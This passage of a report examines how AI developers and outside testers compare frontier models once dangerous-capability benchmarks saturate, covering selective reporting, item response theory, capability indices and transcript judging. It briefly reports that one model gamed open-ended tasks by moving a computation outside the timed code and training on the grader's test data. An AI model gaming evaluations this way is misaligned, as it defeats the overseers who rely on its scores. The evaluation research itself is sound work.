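OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6 Astra is better evidence about motive, because the company had a floor result it could have used to justify a lower classification. Irregular found that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", which resembles the reason OpenAI had given for placing GPT-5.6 below Critical. OpenAI still classified Astra as Critical, and blocked exploit creation and other advanced hacking capabilities in the version it first released. In November, it also classified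 GPT-6.2 Astra as High for AI self-improvement, the first model at that level that it had released outside the company.

These decisions show that OpenAI doesn't always choose the reassuring interpretation. But it made them under unusual scrutiny, after its models had broken into Hugging Face in July, so they may be weak evidence of what a developer does under less scrutiny. A reputation for having the most powerful hacking model also has commercial value, which may have offset some of the drawbacks of the label.

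Developers also have room for judgement after they have chosen a test. In Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, the lowered cutoff and the revised staff survey both supported a more reassuring conclusion, and a count of tests at the ceiling or the floor would miss both.

#### What data would settle it

The most useful evidence would be a list of every dangerous-capability test a developer ran on a model, with the scores, including tests it didn't report. Suppose a developer ran 20 tests, ten of which had scores at the ceiling or the floor, and reported ten of the 20. If it chose which to report without regard to the scores, we would expect about five of the reported tests to be at an extreme, and the chance of eight or more would be about 1.2%. So we could detect a strong preference from one such list, but not from the ten published results alone.

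Even then, a developer might have a good reason for the pattern, such as broken software or sensitive material in the missing tests. Checking this would require the developer to record its reasons before seeing the results. It could also say in advance which tests will count towards a threshold, how many attempts it will make, and what score would change its decision.

A researcher could also trace each test's history across system cards, recording its headroom at the time, whether a harder test was already available, and when the developer stopped reporting it. If developers often kept saturated hazard tests long after a better one existed, the lack of a better test would not explain it, though cost or continuity might. If they dropped tests on which models had just started to succeed, the floor explanation would become much more plausible. The published cards contain much of the necessary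 data, but Campsie and colleagues' collection of 22 cards, with some supporting pages and reports, runs to about 476,000 words.

Outside testers offer a comparison that doesn't depend on the developer's own records. SecureBio chooses its own tests and publishes results for models before and after their release. If its tests regularly showed large jumps missing from the developers' reports on the same models, it would be hard to explain the omissions by cost or the lack of a better test. SecureBio's findings broadly agree with OpenAI's for GPT-6.2 Astra, but that is one model from one developer.

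## How can models be compared once a test has stopped separating them?

Evaluators' main options are to reanalyse existing results, read how the models solved the tasks, build a harder test, or ask an outside body to run every model under the same conditions. Reanalysis and reading take few resources, but neither can reveal much beyond what the old test recorded. Getting new evidence from a harder test or outside testing takes more resources.

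### Reanalysing the results

The simplest reanalysis drops the easy questions and reports scores on the hard ones. The first section described a test with 90 easy questions and ten well-matched ones, on which two models of different ability scored about 3.5 points apart. On the ten hard questions alone, the gap was 24.5 points.

The larger gap is easier to see, but it isn't stronger evidence. With only ten questions left, the standard error grows from 2.6 points to about 22, so the gap falls from 1.3 standard errors to 1.1. In the simple formula behind the example, the number of correct answers contains all the information the results give about a model's ability, so sorting the questions afterwards can show where a lead comes from but can't make it more certain. Real questions also differ in how sharply they separate strong models from weak ones, and giving more weight to the sharper ones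 helps somewhat.

Evaluators also need to decide which questions are hard without using the results of the models they are comparing. If they call a question hard because model A failed it, model A will score zero on the hard questions and model B will look better than it is. Using older models' results is safer.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) takes this approach further. It estimates the difficulty and discrimination of each item in a set of safety benchmarks, including tests of whether models comply with harmful requests. A small fraction of the items was enough to recover the benchmarks' scores and rankings, using either a fixed short list or an adaptive test that chooses each question based on the model's earlier answers. An evaluator could therefore skip most of a saturated test and spend the effort on repeat runs of the informative items. But if two models can answer every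 available question, they will still tie, even on an adaptive test.

These comparisons require results for each question, which developers seldom publish. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that they should. Such data can show which questions still separate models, and whether scores reflect the intended ability or something else, such as answer formatting or questions that leaked into training data. For a hazard test, a developer could release the results by question number and keep the questions private.

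#### Placing many tests on one scale

If one test has no hard items left, another test may have some. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks (41, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*) into one number for each model, so that models that never took the same test can be compared. The method needs some models to have taken more than one test. If some have taken both test A and test B, their scores show how much harder B is than A, and a model that has taken only B can then go on the same scale as one that has taken only A.

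Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula, which treats a whole benchmark much as item response theory treats a single question:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−slope × (capability − difficulty))

The slope determines how quickly scores rise around the 50% mark. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark, have the same difficulty on this scale, but a model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating two close models, but it reaches its ceiling sooner.

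The formula handles a ceiling by treating a near-perfect score as weak information. On ARC-AGI, moving from 50% to 51% corresponds to about 0.2 ECI points, and moving from 98% to 99% corresponds to about 3.3. A couple of wrong entries in the answer key can then shift a model's estimated capability a long way. Epoch AI assumes that scores vary less near the ends of the range, which offsets part of this effect but not all of it. Its noise formula implies the following, if the benchmarks have equal slopes and equal noise:

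| Score on a benchmark | Error in estimated capability, relative to a score of 50% | Benchmarks needed to match one at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 times | 1 |
| 90% | 1.7 times | about 3 |
| 98% | 3.6 times | about 13 |
| 99% | 5.0 times | about 25 |

The interval around the best model's estimated capability widens when few benchmarks are hard enough for it, because one benchmark on which it scores 50% would give as much information as 25 on which it scores 99%. To avoid estimating a model's capability from almost no evidence, Epoch AI includes it only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

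Anthropic ran into this problem with its own version of the index, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that most of the benchmarks were below the model's level, which made its score more uncertain. The company found that its models were improving faster than before, by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.3 depending on where it split the trend. It also warned that a different but equally reasonable choice of benchmarks could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker.

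Ho and colleagues, who developed the method behind the index, think it probably overestimates how hard the newest tests are, because few models have yet done well on them. Adding a very hard benchmark therefore doesn't fix the top of the scale until several models score well above the benchmark's floor.

##### What one number leaves out

Ho and colleagues checked where their formula predicted scores badly. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair test, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google DeepMind's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things. An index that averages over such differences can rate two developers' models as equal when each is clearly better at some tasks. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*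 gives each model four abilities instead of one to try to avoid this.

The loss of detail matters more for dangerous capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum warns that models can perform similarly on general assessments while improving in a narrow domain that is relevant to risk. An index of general capability can't rule that out, so a comparison of hacking ability needs an index built from hacking tests.

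Epoch AI's hacking index put Claude Mythos Preview ahead of GPT-5.5, but the index depended on which scores were available. Epoch AI couldn't use the three completed runs on UK AISI's "Cooling Tower" simulation because UK AISI hadn't published the model's average number of steps. It also left out a new set of Anthropic results on writing exploits, partly because nobody knew the highest achievable score. The choice of tests can also change the conclusion. An analyst's post, *How good is Mythos?*, found Mythos Preview "essentially tied" with GPT-5.5 on all comparable hacking evaluations and at most a few weeks ahead of the trend, whereas Epoch AI's index put it about seven months ahead.

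### Reading how the models solved the tasks

When two models both solve a task, one may go straight to the answer while the other tries many wrong approaches first. Their scores are identical, but the difference shows in their transcripts, the full records of each model's reasoning, messages and tool use. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026), by researchers at LASR Labs, UK AISI and other institutions, tested whether transcripts of correct solutions can predict how models will do on harder tasks.

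The researchers simulated saturation with old results, so that they could check the predictions:

1. They grouped models by the half-year of their release and used each group as a reference for the next. The main experiment had 16 target models, eight from late 2025 and eight from early 2026.
2. They called a question saturated if the three strongest reference models all answered it correctly. The remaining questions were the harder set.
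3. They estimated each model's real ability from the harder set, using item response theory.
4. They took up to 100 saturated questions and kept only the transcripts in which a model had answered correctly, so that accuracy gave no clue to its ability.
5. They predicted each target model's ability from those transcripts, and compared the prediction with the estimate from the harder set.

The questions covered science, maths, coding and hacking. The hacking questions came from Cybench and another capture-the-flag set, InterCode.

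The study compared four ways of using the transcripts. The first measured simple features such as length and style. The second turned each transcript into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. In the third, absolute scoring, an AI judge rated one transcript at a time. In the fourth, pairwise judging, the judge saw two correct solutions to the same task and picked the one it thought came from the more capable model. The study converted these verdicts into ability estimates using comparisons between reference models, whose abilities were known. The baseline used no transcripts and gave every new model the average ability of the reference models.

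The table gives the mean squared error of each method, where lower is better:

| Domain | Baseline | Simple features | Embeddings | Absolute scoring | Pairwise judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Maths | 1.32 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.70 | 1.69 | 1.41 | 0.14 |
| Hacking | 1.39 | 1.57 | 1.29 | 1.48 | 0.26 |
| All four | 1.37 | 0.86 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.26 |

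Pairwise judging reduced the error by a factor of 5.3 and was the only method that significantly beat the baseline overall. It typically missed by about half a unit of ability, compared with 1.2 units for the baseline. It cost only $55 to $105 for each half-year's group of models. In coding and hacking, it beat the baseline with only a tenth of the questions, at a cost of about $6.

#### How far the result goes

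Pairwise judging's improvement over the baseline was statistically significant only in coding and hacking, where models take many steps and have more room to differ. The researchers also repeated the test on earlier periods, and in maths and science pairwise judging failed to beat the baseline in four of ten periods.

Pairwise judging failed worst in early 2025, when the first models that reason at length before answering appeared among the targets. It underestimated their maths ability by 2.1 to 3.0 units. Its mean squared error was 6.20 for the five reasoning models and 0.24 for the three others. Safety testers would particularly want to avoid this mistake, because it made a new and more capable kind of model look weaker than it was.

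The simulated saturation was also milder than real saturation, because weaker models could still fail questions that the top three reference models had solved. When the researchers kept only questions that every model in the comparison had solved, pairwise judging's error rose from 0.19 to 0.49 times the baseline's. In hacking, the error was 0.40 times the baseline's, but in science it was slightly higher than the baseline's.

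The baseline is also easy to beat because new models are usually better than those of the previous half-year, so a method can do much better than the baseline just by detecting that a generation has improved. Telling apart two rivals from the same half-year is harder. The eight targets of early 2026 had hacking abilities between about 1 and 2.1 on the study's overall scale, with a standard deviation of about 0.3, while pairwise judging's typical error for that group was about 0.45. The comparison is rough, because the study measured errors against ability on the harder questions only, and an error that all eight models shared wouldn't affect their order. But the results are better evidence that transcripts can reveal a jump in capability than that they can rank close competitors.

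Limited access to models' reasoning is the main obstacle to comparing developers' models. Hiding that reasoning from the judge increased the error about three- to fourfold in coding, hacking and science. Developers of closed models, which people can use but not download, rarely share it, so the researchers mainly used open-weight models. They also tested six closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with reasoning hidden for every model, and pairwise judging beat the baseline on all six. That test covered only coding, so it isn't clear whether the method would work for closed models on hacking tasks.

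No one has yet used transcripts to compare models on a biology hazard test. An evaluator would need recent reference models of known ability, because predictions got much worse as the reference models got older. Reading transcripts can therefore keep a test useful for a while, but someone still has to measure the reference models on harder questions.

### Building harder or refreshed tests

According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers usually respond to a test that no longer separates models by making a harder version or finding new tasks. The biology tests that followed the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) are examples. A harder test gives scores room to differ again, and it doesn't depend on guesses about what old results mean.

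Cost is the main problem, and it grows with the length of the tasks. The METR researcher who forecast that old benchmarks would soon be unable to rule out danger also estimated the price of extending METR's task suite. METR's method relies on human completion times, so specialists have to do the tasks too. Two attempts at each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require:

2 × 50 × 32 = 3,200 hours

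That is 80 forty-hour weeks, not counting task design. The researcher put the cost at upwards of a million dollars, or more than $310 an hour. In 2024, many academics were shocked that GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, cost about a hundred thousand dollars.

More money can't always speed up test development, because people have to write, check and attempt long tasks before models can take them. Models may reach a test's ceiling before the test is finished, and two models reached the ceiling of UK AISI's Zero Energy simulation the first time it was used.

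A test can separate models for longer if it has no maximum score. Anthropic has stopped reporting its AI research tasks that are scored between 0 and 1 because they no longer distinguish recent models. It kept tasks with no maximum score, such as training a small language model, where Mythos Preview's 52-fold speed-up was clearly ahead of Opus 4.6's 34-fold one.

Open-ended scores are more vulnerable to cheating, however. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview, when asked to speed up a computation, had moved it outside the timed part of the program. In another task, the model found the grader's test data and trained on it. Anthropic excluded such attempts and had people check all the top-scoring ones. A company comparing its scores with a rival's would need to know that the rival had done the same.

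Evaluators can also use problems that nobody has solved, so that no answer can leak before the test. Irregular does this when it asks models to look for unknown weaknesses in real software. But once one model has solved a problem, the solution may end up in the next model's training data, so evaluators should test all the models they want to compare at about the same time.

Scores on a new test cannot be compared directly with scores on an older one. Evaluators can fix this by also running a few older models on the new test, which provides the overlap needed for a common scale. Without that overlap, readers can compare models run on the new test with one another, but not with the earlier model that a developer uses as its safety baseline.

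### One tester for every model

Many of the gaps in the earlier sections came partly from different software, numbers of attempts, refusals and versions of a model. An outside body can hold most of these constant by running the models itself. UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have both done this for models from several developers:

| Tester | Models | Developers | Subject |
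|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 | Anthropic, OpenAI | Hacking |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, Opus 4.5 | DeepSeek, Anthropic | Hacking |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek, OpenAI, Anthropic | Five domains, including hacking |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and leading US and Chinese models | Z.ai and others | Overall capability, hacking, security of AI agents, safeguards |
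| UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 and closed US models | Moonshot AI and others | Hacking |

The list of US models that CAISI ran alongside DeepSeek V4 Pro comes from a news article, Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026). The article also reports that CAISI used nine benchmarks and the simplest form of item response theory, described in the first section.

On CAISI's scale, a gain of 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier across the five domains. On hacking alone, UK AISI found it comparable to Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released five months earlier. Both figures can be right, because they cover different tasks and "months behind" depends on which earlier model the tester picks as the match.

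Government testers can also get access that other outsiders lack. For the Kimi K3 comparison, CAISI reports that the testers switched off the safeguards on the closed US models so that refusals wouldn't lower their scores. The public versions keep those safeguards. The testers ran only some of their hacking evaluations on Kimi K3 because of the way they had to host it, which shows that even a single tester can't always give every model the same tests.

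#### What common conditions can't fix

Running models under the same conditions doesn't raise a test's ceiling. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 performed on par with Mythos Preview in UK AISI's evaluations, which included 95 capture-the-flag tasks, and was slightly ahead on the expert tasks. The comparison was fair, but it applied only to the version of Mythos Preview that UK AISI had at the time, and a newer checkpoint did better.

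"The same conditions" can also reasonably mean more than one thing. Giving each model identical software and an identical budget is fair in one sense, but a model may do much better with software its developer designed for it. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 were 37 points apart for that reason. A standard set-up is preferable for comparing the models themselves, but someone assessing danger would want to see each model at its best, since attackers will choose whichever software works. Outside testers can run both kinds of test if they have time, but they have sometimes had only a few days with a model before its release.

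### The options side by side

| Option | What it needs | Strongest evidence that it works | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reanalyse the results | Results for each item, or scores on many overlapping tests | A hacking index separated Mythos Preview from GPT-5.5 after near-ties on saturated tests | Adds no hard items, so intervals widen at the top |
| Read the transcripts | Full transcripts, and recent reference models of known ability | Error 5.3 times lower than the baseline's for 16 models | Misjudged the first reasoning models, and works less well without the models' reasoning |
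| Build a harder test | Experts, money and months of work | New exploit tests left room between models that older tests couldn't separate | Models may reach the new ceiling quickly |
| Use one outside tester | Access to every developer's model, preferably without safeguards | UK AISI and CAISI have compared models from at least five developers | Doesn't raise the ceiling, and covers only the versions it receives |

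The best way to compare rival developers' models is to have an outside tester run a hard test, because this removes both the differences in set-up and the ceiling. The tester could also make better use of its older tests. Because it keeps the transcripts of every run, it could apply pairwise judging to models from competing companies without any company having to publish hazardous material. To do this well for closed models, it would need the developers to share the models' reasoning as well as their answers.
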